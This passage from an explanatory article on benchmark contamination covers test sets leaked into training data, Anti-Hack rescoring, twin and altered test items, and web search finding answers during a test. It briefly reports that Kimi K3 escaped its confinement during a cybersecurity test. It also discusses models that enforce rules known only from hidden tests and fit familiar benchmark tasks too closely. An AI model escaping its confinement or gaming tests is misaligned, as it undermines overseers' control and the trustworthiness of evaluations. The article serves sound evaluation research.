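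They ran this on 20 benchmarks and four base models: ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Hy3-preview-Base from Tencent and MiMo-V2.5-Base from Xiaomi. Baidu had released its model on 5 November with results comparing it with the other three on 30 benchmarks, according to the Chinese news report *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B* from IT之家. For some of the 20 benchmarks, the table gives the share of the test set that the models reproduced.

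| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in the order of the test set, including their solutions and the original misspelling "examble". After an OpenBookQA question, it produced 15 more questions, 14 of which matched the test completely. It is hard to see how a model could do this without training on the test questions.

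One benchmark, WinoGrande, produced false alarms. It consists of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to say who got the easier cases (Maria) or, in the twin, the harder cases (Sarah). A model given one twin can often write the other without having trained on it. Each of the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of this test, including the two with few matches elsewhere, and Qin and colleagues do not count those matches as evidence of leakage.

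The opposite error, missing a leak, is a bigger worry. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems but checks answers more thoroughly, and its reference solutions can differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% along with their reference solutions. The strict rule, which requires both, makes the benchmark look almost clean even though its questions had plainly reached the model.

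A result of 0% does not prove that a model never saw the test questions in training, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. The model may know a question but not write it out after these prompts, or the length limit may cut off its output too early. On MMLU the limit was only 256 tokens, enough for a few questions. The rule would also miss reworded questions like those in the Soofi S data.

The study is less convincing about the trend in its title. It tested one base model from each of four developers and found that the models differ enormously in how much test material they reproduce. But it tested no earlier versions, so it does not establish that the problem is growing in pre-training.

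### Giving no credit for leaked questions

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE originally solved all 164 HumanEval problems. It had reproduced 158 of them, so at most six correct answers remain, and the score falls from 100% to 6/164, or 3.66%. The averages over the 20 benchmarks changed as follows:

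| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But it could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them, so its score of 3.66% probably understates the share of such problems it can solve. In the example at the start of this section, the Anti-Hack score would be 48%, although the system solves 60% of unfamiliar questions. If the search has found every question the system already knew, the Anti-Hack score is a lower bound on ability.

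Leaving out the leaked questions gives different results from marking them wrong. The ERNIE figures below come from the published percentages and the size of each test.

| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the questions not found to have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% (71 of 73) |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% (147 of 293) |

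GPQA illustrates the score formula. ERNIE reproduced 155 of the 448 questions, so c is 34.6%. It answered 118 of those correctly (m = 76.1%) and 147 of the other 293 (a = 50.2%). The formula gives 0.654 × 50.2% + 0.346 × 76.1% = 59.2%, which matches ERNIE's original score. On these figures, the leak added about 9 points, and without it ERNIE would have scored about the same as its three rivals, which got between 48% and 51%. On OpenBookQA, the leak covered 85% of the test but added only about 1 point, because ERNIE did almost as well on the other questions.

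The same calculation across all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84, which would still put it first. That average is probably too high, because the strict rule misses leaks and some of the remaining questions may also have been in the training data. Undetected leaks can also make the Anti-Hack score too high, in which case it is no longer a lower bound. On HumanEval+, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.7% under the strict rule but only 1.2% if reproducing the question alone counts as a leak. The leaks make Baidu's published comparison unreliable, but the reversed ranking doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

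### Questions the system cannot have seen

Instead of searching for leaks, a tester can use new questions, which directly measure how well the system does on questions it hasn't seen. The simplest choice is questions dated after the system's training, like the newer problems in the Qwen2.5 experiment or the later attacks on smart contracts described above. The tester has to know when training ended, but providers don't always give a clear date and may keep updating a model. The new questions may also be harder than the old ones, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to exposure.

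Twins reduce that problem. They are new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. If a system scores 67% on the original test and 60% on the twins, the 7-point gap estimates c(m − a). The classic example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new grade-school problems that Scale AI commissioned in 2024 to match GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues found that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. If the twins are slightly harder than the original questions, a clean model will appear contaminated.

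Comparing scores on two loosely similar tests gives much weaker evidence, because one test may simply be harder. DeepSWE is a programming benchmark of 113 tasks written from scratch, and Epoch AI notes that the solutions were never merged into the public projects the tasks are based on. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggested that contamination of older tests might be part of the reason. But DeepSWE's tasks are long and hard, and even the best model in that comparison solved only 70% of them. A small model could fail them all even if it had never seen a SWE-bench Pro question.

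Altering the original questions preserves more of their difficulty. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions twice, once in different words and once with indirect descriptions in place of the main names. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions.

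These results are hard to interpret. An indirect description adds a reasoning step, so scores may drop because the questions are harder. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, scored 8.9 points higher on its own rewordings than on the originals, possibly because of self-bias. The average drop on the indirect questions is 7.0 points in the results by model but 11.5 in the results by subject, although both should average the same answers. Reddy and Karmakar point out that law and ethics had the largest drops and say that these subjects were also among the most exposed online, but neither of the two sets they used, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, is in their list of the 15 most exposed subjects.

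For programming, Lo and Lo released MaxxBench in October 2026. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and checks to fit. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two recent models:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
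| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |

Both models came out after DeepSWE, so they may have trained on its tasks. They may also have trained on similar tasks, which can raise a score without any leak. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and interpret the drops as a sign that the models fit familiar tasks too closely. But the altered tasks may also be harder for every model. A model that has learned how programmers usually name files may handle an unusual instruction badly even if it has never seen the original task. Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out would help, because exposure could not explain a drop in its score.

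### Rules that appear only in the hidden tests

A system can show that it has seen a test by following a rule that nobody gave it. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks to carry out on a computer, then checks the results with hidden tests. Qin and colleagues report that Schaeffer and Räuker, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), studied this model from the Chinese company Moonshot and found that in 23.3% of attempts it treated rules found only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

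Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced such a rule in 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) and Kimi K3 in 1 (1.6%). When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning and had it list the instructions it had received, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) and Kimi K3 in 6 (9.1%).

One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This is some evidence that the task had reached the model, but music textbooks give standard ranges, so the model could have supplied them from general knowledge. A model asked to list instructions may also make some up, and an AI judge decided which rules counted. The difference between the two versions of Kimi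 is stronger evidence, though the newer version may just be better at guessing what a test would check. The result from the edited task is the most persuasive, because a model that was only guessing sensible rules would be unlikely to keep one that its instructions contradict.

### Answers found during the test

All these methods are used to check for exposure before the test. A system with internet access may also find the answers during the test. Chivers (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that Kimi K3 escaped its confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online.

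When a system can search the web, the tester can check the record of the pages it opened for copies of the test, then block those pages and run the test again. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) used this method on three benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Agents with web search found copies of the test with its answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions. With that site blocked, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The effect on the whole score was therefore less than half a percentage point, but it could be much larger for a system that searches more persistently or a test whose answers are easier to find. Blocking one site also leaves the system able to find copies on others.

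### Why the route usually stays unknown

Detection methods can provide good evidence that a system was exposed to a question, but they seldom show how the question reached it. ERNIE reproduced questions in the order of the test set, which suggests that it trained on a copy of the whole file rather than on scattered quotations. That file could have come from the benchmark's own page, from another project that reused the benchmark or from a training collection like QA-base. Baidu says its data includes web pages, code repositories and synthetic question-and-answer material, and any of these could have contained the test. The copied text does not show whether anyone at Baidu knew the test was in the data.

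Hidden rules are no easier to trace. Kimi K3.1 Pro could have learned them from published test files, other people's write-ups or training on the tasks. Soofi S is an exception because outsiders could read the data, and the developers could then trace the questions to the program that selected them.

If a later model completes the titration question with "18.6 mL", the institute still won't know whether the leak came from the chemist's chatbot, a provider's stored logs or an annotator who reused the problem. It could prepare by giving each party a slightly different version, with 18.6 mL in one and 18.7 mL in another, and recording who received which. If a model then gave 18.7 mL, that would point to the party that received that version. This works only for parties the institute deals with directly, and only if the volume stays the same when the problem is copied or reworded.
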